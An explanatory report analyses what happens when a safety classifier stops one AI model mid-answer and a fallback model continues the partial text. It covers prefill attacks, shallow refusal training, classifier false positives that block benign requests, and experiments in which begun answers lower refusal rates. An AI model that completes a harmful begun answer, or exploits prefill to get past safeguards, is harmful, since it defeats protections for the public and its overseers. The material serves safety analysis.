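# Safety risks when one AI model continues an answer another model was stopped from finishing

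## How a stopped answer reaches a second model

Companies offer large language models, which are programs that generate text, to the public as chat assistants. Many of these services run a safety filter, separate software that checks the user's request and the model's answer and can stop the answer if the text seems to involve a forbidden topic such as weapons or malware. In an arrangement called a fallback, some services then send the blocked request to a different model, often a less capable one, which answers instead.

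The safety filter can stop the first model before it has written anything or in the middle of a sentence. If there is a partial answer, the second model can either start afresh from the user's request or continue from the last word. Continuing gives the reader one unbroken answer, but it also presents a model that might have declined the request with the beginning of an answer the filter has just stopped. The safety question is whether the second model then takes on the risk that caused the stop.

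### One token at a time

Language models work with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare word, or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, the model computes p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the calculation. The formula has no term for whether the earlier tokens came from the user, this model, or another model.

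Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, and this model only continues whatever text it receives. Further training on conversations turns it into a chat model, which answers as an assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, explains that a chat is still a single sequence of tokens. Each message has a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, or "assistant" for the model. Software joins the messages into one sequence and, in most formats, inserts control tokens that mark who is speaking and where a message ends. The markers a model expects depend on its training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the other's.

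To get a reply, the software typically adds the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may keep writing the user's message instead of answering it. A closing token marks the end of the reply. If that token is missing, the assistant's turn is still open, and whatever the model generates next becomes part of the same answer.

### Refusals and blocks

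A chat model can refuse a request by saying, in a sentence or two, that it will not help. It generates this refusal token by token, like any other answer. A classifier block comes from outside the model. A classifier is a program, usually a trained model itself, that sorts text into categories, and a service can cut off an answer when the classifier puts the text in a forbidden category. Microsoft says that Azure OpenAI, for example, runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of classification models.

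The industry uses the word "refusal" inconsistently. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* treats refusals written by the model as ordinary text responses and reserves the status "refusal" for cases in which a classifier intervened. An Anthropic billing guide distinguishes the two but lists both under that status. The difference matters for a handover because when a classifier cuts an answer off partway, the first model has usually not refused. It was answering, so the partial output (the text written by then) is normally the opening of a compliant answer.

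Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company's main guide to the subject, distinguishes blocks that come before any output from blocks that come partway through an answer. If the block comes before any output, the second model can receive only the request. If it comes partway through and the service was streaming, that is, showing the answer as the model wrote it, the reader has already seen the partial output. A service that holds answers back until they are complete can drop the fragment before anyone reads it.

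Safeguards can block harmless requests. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the company's safeguards as "intentionally broad" and says it is working to reduce false positives. The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Other providers also have false positives. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer building a French chatbot reports that the filter blocked an instruction to ask users whether they prefer formal or informal address, labelling it as sexual content of medium severity. This is one person's complaint, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

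### Three forms of handover

Suppose a student asks how many grams of carbon dioxide form when 8.4 grams of baking soda react completely with vinegar. The correct answer is 4.4 grams. The first model writes, "Baking soda has a molar mass of 84 grams per mole, so 8.4 grams is 0.10 moles, and each mole of baking soda releases one mole of". A classifier then wrongly flags this question about household chemicals and a gas as dangerous, and the answer stops mid-sentence.

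In a restart, the second model receives only the student's question. It starts from the beginning in a new assistant turn, and may use the same method as the first model, start with the balanced equation, or decline to answer. The first model's unfinished sentence cannot affect this response because none of its tokens are in the sequence.

In a continuation, the software places the half-sentence after the marker that opens the assistant's turn and leaves the turn open. The sequence now ends with "one mole of", and the most likely next tokens are "carbon dioxide". The second model completes the sentence, multiplies 0.10 by 44, and gives 4.4 grams. If the first model had written 48 instead of 84, the second would have had a wrong number to build on or to notice and correct. Raschka, a writer on machine learning, points out that the software must not insert another assistant-start marker, because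 that would produce a different sequence. A continuation can easily happen by accident, because one of the standard tools that Hugging Face describes treats a conversation that ends with an assistant message as an unfinished answer by default and has the model extend it.

Continuation can also keep the second model from reasoning before it answers. Some recent models write out their reasoning in a separate block before the visible answer. With the open models that the Hugging Face guide covers, supplying the start of the visible answer closes that block before generation begins, so the second model cannot use it to think about the request, as it could after a restart.

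Both forms exist in commercial services. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a retry as either the original request unchanged or the original request plus one assistant message that repeats the partial output. AWS, which sells access to the same models, also says the second model can either regenerate the response or continue from the point of interruption.

The remaining form is quotation, in which the software or the student writes a new user message that contains the half-sentence and asks the second model to finish it. The words are the same as in the continuation, but they now appear in the user's turn, as material somebody has supplied. The second model starts its own turn after them, so it can finish the calculation, point out a mistake in it, or decline, without having to break off mid-sentence.

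Software does not always keep these forms separate. A program can leave the fragment in the history as though it were a finished assistant message, then add a user message asking for more. *The Message You Never Sent*, a developer's account of a bug in the agent software OpenClaw, describes a fallback that replaced the user's message with the generic instruction "Continue where you left off". A usage limit triggered the switch in that case, but the same code could also run after a safety filter stopped the first model. The second model's response to such an instruction would depend on the rest of the conversation.

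### Prefill

Continuation is a form of prefill, which means placing text in the assistant's turn that the model did not generate in that run. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 distinguishes two kinds. Partial-turn prefill puts an unfinished assistant message at the end of the conversation for the model to complete. Full-turn prefill inserts whole assistant messages earlier in the conversation, as if the model had written them. Continuing a blocked answer is partial-turn prefill, but if the software closes the fragment and stores it in the history as a finished message, it becomes full-turn prefill. Anthropic calls partial-turn prefill the more powerful technique and has not made it generally available to outside users since Claude Opus 4.6.

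Most uses of prefill are mundane. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, documentation for earlier models, recommends it to developers whose programs need answers in a fixed format. If the developer supplies an opening curly bracket, the model skips its usual introduction and goes straight to the structured data. A character's name in square brackets helps the model stay in a role-play. Prefill is also a known method of attack, because an attacker can supply the first words of an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) tests this attack on many models whose weights anyone can download.

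A model can depart from an opening inserted in its turn. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied this with questions of taste, such as whether the model would choose independent games or blockbusters. They picked harmless topics so that nobody could confuse a reaction to the inserted text with an ordinary refusal. In some tests they supplied about the first 25 words of an answer, cut off mid-sentence. In others they inserted a complete earlier answer, followed by a user message asking for a final choice. They recorded whether the model adopted the inserted view, and asked it afterwards whether any of its earlier words had come from elsewhere.

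Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted view but still accepted the text as its own in 12% of trials with cut-off openings and 28% with complete earlier answers. It went along with the inserted view but later said the text was not its own in 28% of trials with cut-off openings and only 4% with complete answers. So a second model could in principle recognise foreign text without departing from it, or depart from it without recognising it. It is uncertain how far this carries over to a blocked answer. A preference for one sort of game is weak compared with a trained refusal, and the inserted passages were written for the experiment, whereas a real partial output comes from another model trying to answer the same question.

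### Three risks

"Taking on the risk" can mean several different things, and they call for different evidence.

One risk is that harmful text is released before the stop. If the classifier reacts late, the partial output may already contain the dangerous part, and if the answer is streamed, the user has already received it. This risk depends on the first model, the speed of the classifier and how the service delivers text. The second model can add to the harm or decline to, but restarting the answer does not withdraw text the user has already received.

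The partial output may also make the second model less likely to refuse. This can be tested by giving the second model the same request with and without the partial output and comparing the probability of refusal. If that probability is lower with the partial output, the handover itself has weakened the refusal. A second model that rarely refuses even without the partial output is a different problem, which would also occur if the model restarted the answer from the request alone. A study that compares the first model's refusals with the second model's, but doesn't include such a restart, cannot distinguish these two problems.

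The second model can also add new harmful content. However, it can fail to refuse and still contribute nothing useful, because it does not know the answer or drifts into generalities. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this issue in an audit of the closely related Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks switched on. Falling back made scores slightly worse on several measures because the models that took over were less aligned, meaning that they behaved less as their developer intended. But they were also less capable of giving serious help with harm. Anthropic adds that, at scores as low as those in the audit, some of the measures mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help rather than how severe the help is.

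However, a weaker second model is less reassuring when it continues an answer than when it starts over, because the first model may have already done the hard part. In the student's problem, the first model has already converted grams to moles, the step that takes some chemistry, when the classifier intervenes. The second model only has to multiply by 44. With a dangerous request, testing the second model alone would miss what it can do when given the first model's partial answer.

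## What deployed systems do with a blocked answer

Anthropic has changed its rules for unfinished answers several times since 2025. At first it offered prefill to all developers. It later withdrew partial-turn prefill from its new models, then made one exception, which lets a second model continue an answer that a safety classifier has stopped.

### How Anthropic's rules changed

In 2025 Anthropic told developers that prefilling a few sentences of Claude's reply could "vastly improve" its performance in some cases. One example asks for Claude's favourite colour and supplies the start of the reply. In the supplied text, Claude has no favourite as an AI assistant but picks green anyway. The text ends at "because", so the model only has to give a reason. In January of that year Anthropic extended prefill to requests in which Claude uses tools, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

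Anthropic set a stricter rule for answers that a classifier had stopped. By September 2025 it required developers to remove or rewrite the refused turn before continuing the conversation. Anthropic said that the refusals would continue if developers left the turn in place. It had begun reporting such stops to developers with the Claude 4 models, the first of which came out in May 2025. Its stated reason for the rule did not mention handing the answer to a second model.

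Anthropic stopped allowing partial-turn prefill in its API with Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls the technique "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models" and says that Opus 4.6 is still vulnerable to full-turn prefill, though less so than other models.

Anthropic made the change model by model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 rejected prefill from their launch in June 2026. As late as October 2026, Anthropic was warning developers who moved from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 that requests with prefill could fail.

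The exception for blocked answers arrived with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is open to all customers and has additional classifiers. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that falling back to Claude Opus 4.8 on every biology and cybersecurity topic allowed the company to release Fable 5 sooner for everything else. Opus 4.8 therefore had to serve many legitimate users as well as the few who wanted something dangerous.

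If a classifier stopped Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer, a developer could now send the partial output to Opus 4.8 as the start of its answer. Bricken and colleagues describe this as "something normally not allowed in Opus 4.8 requests".

At launch, Opus 4.8 was the only model that could take over, and the stream did not mark a switch that happened before any output. Anthropic now marks those switches too, and since July developers have been able to let the company choose the second model based on the category of the block. In September it resumed charging for some requests that a classifier blocks before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies to categories in which it measures few false positives, including biology. In a streamed answer, the second model still continues from the partial output.

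### What the second model receives

Developers who use the API have to turn on fallback for each request. They can name up to three models, which the API tries in order, or leave the choice to Anthropic. Only a classifier block triggers this kind of fallback. If the first model is overloaded, the developer receives an ordinary error, and if the second is overloaded, the developer receives the first model's refusal.

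When a refusal stops a streamed answer partway through, the API closes the first model's text block and inserts a marker naming both models and the refusal category, such as "cyber" or "bio". The second model then continues from the partial output in the same stream.

The marker is data for the developer's program, which may or may not display it. The program has to check for the marker to detect a change of model, because the API sends the first model's name at the start of the stream and cannot change it afterward. If another classifier stops the second model, the next model on the list can take over, so one answer may contain text from more than two models.

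Anthropic passes only the text blocks of the partial output to the second model. Any blocks that record the first model's reasoning or tool use stay in the response that the developer receives. The second model therefore receives the first model's visible statements without the reasoning that led to them, including any doubts about the request.

Anthropic restricts the transfer of reasoning more generally. According to its *Preserved thinking*, the company encrypts reasoning blocks to hinder distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output to copy its abilities. It also limits the movement of sessions and reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. For example, Opus 4.8 cannot read reasoning blocks from Fable 5.1, and the API removes them. These measures are aimed at copying rather than blocked answers, but because of them the second model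 in a fallback usually has to work from the visible text.

If a developer asks for the whole answer at once instead of streaming it, and a classifier stops the first model partway through, the API leaves out the partial output. The second model answers without seeing it. The developer still pays for the tokens the first model generated, but never receives the text.

The developer's choice of delivery determines whether the second model continues the answer or starts over, regardless of what the classifier found. When the same question is blocked at the same word, the second model continues the answer in a streamed chat but starts over in a program that waits for the full response. Sending a set of requests both ways would roughly measure the effect of the partial output, although the first model would not write the same opening every time.

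Anthropic also supplies code that developers can install in their own programs to handle retries. This code joins the second model's output to the open stream. Anthropic states that each retry sends the original request again, but does not specify whether the partial output goes with it. Automatic fallback is unavailable for batches, which are large sets of requests that a developer submits together. Developers have to collect the refused requests and send them to another model themselves.

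### Conditions on a developer's own retry

Developers can also write the retry themselves. In this case the exception for prefill comes with a billing arrangement called fallback credit.

Services often cache the processed form of a long conversation so that the next request costs less. Each model has its own cache, so switching models normally means paying to fill a new one. According to Bricken and colleagues, writing to the cache costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, and reading from it costs a tenth of the normal price. Opus 4.8 input costs $5 per million tokens, so for a conversation of 100,000 tokens, writing costs about 63 cents at the lower rate and reading costs 5 cents. Fallback credit refunds the difference.

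When a classifier blocks an eligible request, the API returns a code for the credit and a true-or-false value. If the value is true, the developer may add the partial output as an assistant message for the second model to continue. Otherwise, the second model has to start the answer over.

Anthropic sets these conditions for using the code:

- The retry must match the refused request in everything that shapes the prompt, including the system instructions, the messages and the tools. The added assistant message is the only exception. Developers may change settings such as the model and the maximum length of the answer.
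- The retry must arrive within five minutes of the refusal.
- It must come from the same organisation and the same workspace, which is a subdivision of an organisation's account. Some cloud platforms have no workspaces and check the caller's identity instead.
- The second model must be a permitted target for the first. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 can hand over to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Opus 5 can hand over only to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 only to Sonnet 5.

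If the API rejects a continuation, Anthropic usually advises the developer to start over by sending the original request with the code, and then without it if that also fails. After five minutes, the developer can still retry, but without the credit.

AWS applies similar rules, including the five-minute limit, on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes the credit as a way to reduce costs, since a developer can always retry without it.

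The conditions allow a continuation only when a classifier has just blocked the request. This is much narrower than the prefill that Anthropic withdrew in February, which let developers write any opening. But the conditions do not address the possibility that a genuine partial output makes the second model less likely to refuse.

### Why services continue an answer

One reason to continue a blocked answer is that the reader has already seen part of it. If the second model started over, the program would have to remove text from the screen or show two beginnings. Bricken and colleagues write of Anthropic's system, "Nothing streamed is ever discarded."

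Tool use is another reason to continue an answer instead of restarting it. Before the block, the first model may have searched the web or run code on Anthropic's servers. If the second model restarts, it may have to repeat that work, in which case the developer pays twice. Repeating a tool call could be worse if the tool changes something outside the conversation, for instance by sending a message or placing an order.

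When server tools have already run, Anthropic accepts the credit code only if the retry continues the partial response. A retry without the code still works, but it runs the tools again and charges for them again. If the developer has also required a particular output format or forced the model to use a tool, no retry can use the code, because the API does not allow the added assistant message needed to continue the response.

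Automatic fallback in a stream passes only the text to the second model, whereas the message a developer adds to continue the answer also repeats completed server tool calls. If the first model had found and organised the relevant information before it was stopped, the second model could start from those results when a developer continues the answer this way.

Both reasons would apply equally to an answer that a network fault interrupted. They explain why continuation is convenient, but they are not evidence of whether the second model will refuse a dangerous request.

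### Discarding or keeping the partial output

Anthropic tells developers, in the same guide that describes continuation, to treat any partial output from a refusal as incomplete and discard it. This advice can be reconciled with the fallback feature if it applies only to responses that end in a refusal, where no model has finished the answer and the developer is left with a fragment. After a successful fallback, the response ends normally and the fragment is the first part of a complete answer.

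This reading fits a developer's own retry less well, because the developer may send the first response's partial output to another model even though that response ended in a refusal. Anthropic does not explain how the advice to discard applies here. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers should use the permission that comes with the refusal and should not paste the partial response into a completed assistant turn, which would make it a full-turn prefill.

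After a successful fallback, the partial output remains in the conversation. Anthropic instructs developers to keep the text and the marker in the next request. They should remove the first model's reasoning and any calls it made to tools that run in the developer's own program. On the next turn, the second model reads an earlier assistant message that both models wrote, including the text the first model produced before a classifier stopped it.

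In September 2025, developers had to remove the refused turn from the conversation before continuing, but now they can leave the text in place and switch models.

### Which model takes over

Anthropic chooses the second model according to the topic that triggered the block. The company describes the routing in its apps in its help page on Fable models and in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5:

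| Topic of the block | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology that could serve good or harmful ends | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback; similar safeguards to Opus 4.8 |
| Development of frontier language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

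The routing depends on what Anthropic thinks each model can do. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long biology research tasks that could lead to significant risk, so Opus 5 is allowed to answer biology questions that Fable 5 hands over. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own fallback, and requests that Fable 5 is blocked from answering go directly to the older Opus 4.8. This reasoning applies most clearly when the second model restarts the answer, because it then has only its own abilities to draw on.

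The second model's classifiers can also block the request, in which case the API tries the next model on the list or, if none remain, returns a refusal. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on Opus 5 and the Fable models check everything the model reads. That would include a partial output from Fable 5, though Anthropic does not discuss this case, and a filter set for one model may not suit text from another.

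Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation directly to the second model for about an hour, if they include the fallback setting. The blocked material is still in the history, so the first model would probably be blocked again, and the developer could have to pay for another failed attempt. Anthropic recognises the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from the messages so far, and does not store the messages for this purpose. It does not guarantee this routing, so the first model may sometimes receive a later request.

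In Claude's apps, the second model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. A false positive can therefore move the rest of a conversation to a weaker model, including unrelated later questions. Anthropic warns that if the user switches back while the original request is still in the conversation, the same safeguards may cause another fallback. Editing the earlier message often helps avoid this.

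Programs that run several AI agents, which are models carrying out tasks with tools, can end up using more than one model. Bricken and colleagues explain that a refusal switches only the agent that received it to a fallback model. The others stay on Fable 5, and each agent needs its own fallback setting.

### Apps and other services

In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, fallback is on by default. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the apps tell the user which model took over. If users turn fallback off, a block pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves.

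Anthropic says its apps run a blocked request again on an Opus model in the same conversation. It does not explain what happens to an answer already partly on the screen, so it is unclear whether the Opus model receives that text, although running the request again suggests that the model starts over.

Other companies also reroute requests. In 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model. Gateways such as LiteLLM and OpenRouter give developers access to models from many companies and let them specify fallback models. Rerouting does not necessarily mean that the second model continues the first one's answer. If a service chooses the model before the answer begins, there is no partial output to pass on. If it switches after an answer has started, the risk depends on whether it sends the second model the unfinished text or only the original request.

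## What follows from how text is generated

A restart and a continuation sample from different probability distributions, even when the model's weights are the same. Let x be the user's request, z the partial output, and y the text that the second model adds. A restart samples y from P(y | x), while a continuation samples it from P(y | x, z). A refusal is one possible value of y. A safety test that sends only bare requests measures how often the model refuses under P(y | x), but not how often it refuses under P(y | x, z).

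### Beginning an answer and carrying on with it

A complete harmful answer consists of an opening and the rest. By the chain rule of probability,

P(opening, rest | x) = P(opening | x) × P(rest | x, opening).

Suppose a model starts to help with a dangerous request 1% of the time and, once it has started, finishes 90% of the time. A user who sends only the request gets the full answer 0.9% of the time, so the model looks safe, but only because it rarely starts. If the model is instead given an answer that another model has already started, it finishes 90% of the time.

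*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* explains formally why the second factor can be so high. Safety training makes refusal words likely immediately after a harmful request, but once the response has a compliant opening, a refusal is statistically unusual.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traces this to how developers train models. People who write example answers for a model to imitate do not naturally write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself produces. A model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so there is almost no harmful text to penalise later in its answers.

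Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that, after the first few tokens of any answer in the safety-training data, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes to the model's weights barely affect the distribution. Lyu and colleagues show that the distribution's gradient, which measures how strongly it responds to such changes, stays below C√(2ε), where C is a constant. Late tokens therefore contribute little to the training, and their probabilities change little because of it. The model learns a new way to begin its reply to a harmful request, but its behaviour later in the reply stays close to the base model's.

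The assumption is stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small and fairly old models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but to about 0.5 rather than nearly 1. They consider that high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would work, and think it supports a weaker version of the assumption. The theorem also requires a low learning rate, and a lower one for longer training runs, so it doesn't cover training that changes the weights a lot.

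More general arguments support the same conclusion. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training changes how often a model uses its abilities but doesn't remove its ability to write harmful text. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves, within a simplified framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. But the proof shows only that such a prompt exists, and the partial output the first model happened to write may not be one.

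None of this determines the size of the gap between the two refusal rates, and the rates can change differently from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 at resisting misuse in general but slightly more susceptible to prefill.

### Which answers a filter stops midway

Data on how models refuse support the earlier point that a partial output is normally the opening of a compliant answer. Qi and colleagues tested 330 harmful instructions and found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and that Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. If refusals normally appear in the first words, a fragment several sentences long with no refusal almost certainly comes from a model that was answering. A refusal is also less likely to trigger a classifier, although it could if it names the dangerous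 topic. Newer models may refuse in more varied ways, or later in the answer, which would weaken this inference.

An opening that complies with the request is the kind most likely to lower the second model's refusal rate. The harmful requests that reach the second model are also unusual because they have already got past the first model's own refusal, sometimes through misleading wording that may also work on the second model. A refusal rate measured on a standard list of harmful requests could therefore overstate how often the second model would refuse these, even if it starts the answer over.

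But the first model may also have answered because the request was harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. If the request is harmless, a partial output that makes the second model less likely to refuse does no damage, and may even help by preventing a second mistaken refusal.

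False alarms can account for most blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update to Fable 5's original broad classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. If all the requests that the update newly let through were harmless, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks in those tests were false alarms. A cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added in June had the opposite effect, at least for a time, flagging harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch on independent tests of Fable 5, calls capability scores a moving target because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. The share of blocks that are harmless can change for the same reason. These figures do not separate blocks that came midway through an answer from blocks that came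 before any output.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A service blocks 1,000 answers midway, of which 900 are harmless and 100 would help someone do harm. The second model refuses 90% of the harmful requests when it starts from scratch, and 40% when it continues from the partial answer. A filter then checks the completed answers and catches 80% of the harmful ones.

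| | Restart | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 100 |
| Refused by the second model | 90 | 40 |
| Harmful answers completed | 10 | 60 |
| Left after the filter | 2 | 12 |

Continuation completes six times as many harmful answers, even though 90% of the blocked answers were harmless. The filter reduces both numbers by the same proportion, so the ratio stays six to one. The ratio would change if the filter detected one kind of answer better than the other.

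Now suppose the service improves its first classifier and stops blocking 850 of the 900 harmless answers. Continuation still completes 60 harmful answers, but the service now blocks only 150 answers in total. The rate per fallback therefore rises from 6% to 40% without any increase in harm. A company that published only the rate would appear to have made its system more dangerous.

People who want something dangerous can also try more than once. After the filter, each harmful request in the example has a 2% chance of success with a restart and a 12% chance with a continuation. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 18% with restarts and 72% with continuations. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because someone who fails can change the wording, and the service may detect the repetition.

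Continuation can also reduce wrongful refusals, which the table leaves out. If the second model wrongly refused 5% of the 900 harmless requests when starting from scratch but only 1% when continuing, 36 more people would get an answer. Whether that is worth ten additional harmful answers depends on what those harmful answers contain.

### What a weaker second model can add

The 12 answers would matter less if the second model had little dangerous knowledge. Anthropic relies on this argument when it passes biology questions from Fable 5 to Opus 5.

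The company applies a similar standard to jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic gave the same task to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Fable 5.

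Anthropic calls this measure "capability gain" in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, meaning how far the output takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would rate as severe. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

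By this standard, a restart is fairly easy to judge. The weaker model could write everything in the second answer from the request alone, so if that model is widely available, the gain is small. A continuation must be judged together with the partial output. The second model's capability limits only what it adds, and the first model may already have done the hard part, as in the baking-soda problem. Completing the answer can make a large difference even when the missing part is easy to write, because a hard calculation may be useless to someone who cannot carry out the routine steps after it.

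*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) demonstrated a deliberate version of this division of labour. The adversary gives the difficult but innocent parts of a task to a strong, well-behaved model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker one, and gets harmful results far more often than with either model alone. In a fallback, the task is divided wherever the classifier happens to stop the first model, which may be before or after the difficult part.

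A weaker model may not be able to make use of a stronger model's beginning. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested this on ten openly available models, using mathematics problems that each model could solve at most once in eight attempts. They gave the weaker model the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's reasoning and let it finish. On the problems that were hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. On problems selected for each model separately, the average was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the partial texts already contained the correct answer. Some models rejected a correct answer in the text they were given and went on to a wrong one.

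This supports the capability argument for tasks in which the second model still has to work something out. The 18.6% matters differently for safety, though. A model that abandons the correct answer in a mathematics test has failed, but if the partial output contains a dangerous answer, that answer stays on the user's screen even when the second model abandons it. The test also used small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and they continued private reasoning rather than the visible text that Anthropic's fallback passes on.

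Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, offer a way to measure how much a partial text helps the model that reads it. They showed two small models progressively longer portions of the reasoning of 12 stronger ones and recorded how often the small models reached the correct answer. This gives a curve, f(s), where f is the rate of correct answers and s is the share of the reasoning shown. If the same method were applied to a fallback model, f(0) would correspond to restarting the answer, and f(s) − f(0) would measure how much the partial output helps.

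The small models' gains depended on how the stronger model wrote as well as on its ability. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped a weaker model. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which wrote at greater length, ranked first. In a separate test, small models judged whether the reasoning was correct. On graduate-level science questions, reasoning that helped them more was no easier for them to check after accounting for length. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to facts in the text that small models do not have and cannot work out. Such facts would be a concern in a biology answer because the second model could repeat or build on information that it could not have supplied itself.

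### A filter for one model and a text by two

Anthropic sets safeguards for each model and policy category according to what the model can do. A weaker model can reasonably have a looser filter, because the worst text it can write is less dangerous. This reasoning assumes that the model wrote the text the filter is checking.

That is only partly true of a continuation, and each way of setting the second filter has a drawback. If the filter applies the first model's standard to the joined text, it will probably stop the answer again at once, because the text includes the passage that caused the first block. In the invented example, the 900 harmless answers would be lost along with the 100 harmful ones, and the fallback would have no purpose. If the filter applies the second model's looser standard, it lets the harmless answers through, but it may also let through a passage that was acceptable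 only on the assumption that a weaker model had written it. If the filter checks only the new text, it may find only a few routine steps.

Tests can also overlook the text that a model is continuing. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, the graders saw the request and the text that the model added, but not the inserted opening, so that the opening could not bias their judgement. This is the right choice for measuring what the model itself contributes, but a test of fallbacks graded this way would miss anything dangerous that the first model had already written.

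The mismatch matters only for some blocks. A looser filter is right for requests in the first model's safety margin, because these were probably harmless. After a restart, the second model writes the whole answer itself, so its own filter is appropriate.

### What a risk estimate would require

The calculation in the example has a simple general form:

harmful answers that reach users = N × h × (1 − r) × (1 − c)

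Suppose N answers are blocked midway and a share h of them are harmful. The second model refuses a share r of the harmful ones, and the filter catches a share c of those it completes. The number of harmful answers that get through is then N × h × (1 − r) × (1 − c). For the continuation, this is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 12.

To estimate h, people would have to review a sample of answers blocked midway, since the classifier cannot check its own mistakes. They would have to repeat this whenever the company changed the classifier. In its guide to fallbacks, Anthropic names the categories in which it finds few false positives but gives no rates.

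Testers would have to measure the refusal rate r with and without the partial output, using text from real blocked answers. They would have to measure the catch rate c on joined answers that the second model completed. A disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filter, in which case a catch rate measured on ordinary harmful text would be too high.

The formula also counts every harmful answer equally, though one of the 12 could be worse than the other 11 combined. To judge severity, experts would have to compare each joined answer with the partial output alone and with what the second model writes after a restart. They would also need to know where the first model was stopped, because the second model has much more left to do if the block came after one sentence than if it came just before the final step.

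## Experiments in which the answer is begun for the model

To measure how much a begun answer weakens refusal, researchers send a model harmful requests, supply the first words of each reply, and let the model continue. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests that lead to an answer a grader judges harmful. Most of these researchers were studying misuse of open models, whose users can put any text in the assistant's turn, and not fallbacks, so their results apply only indirectly to a handover.

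### The first few tokens

Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, tested the chat versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna, two early families of open models, on 485 harmful requests. The base version of Llama-2, which has no safety training, wrote the openings of the answers. Vega and colleagues had each opening agree to the request, begin the answer and break off mid-sentence, because they expected that a model would rarely switch to refusing at that point. A classifier that stops an answer midway can leave the second model at a similar point.

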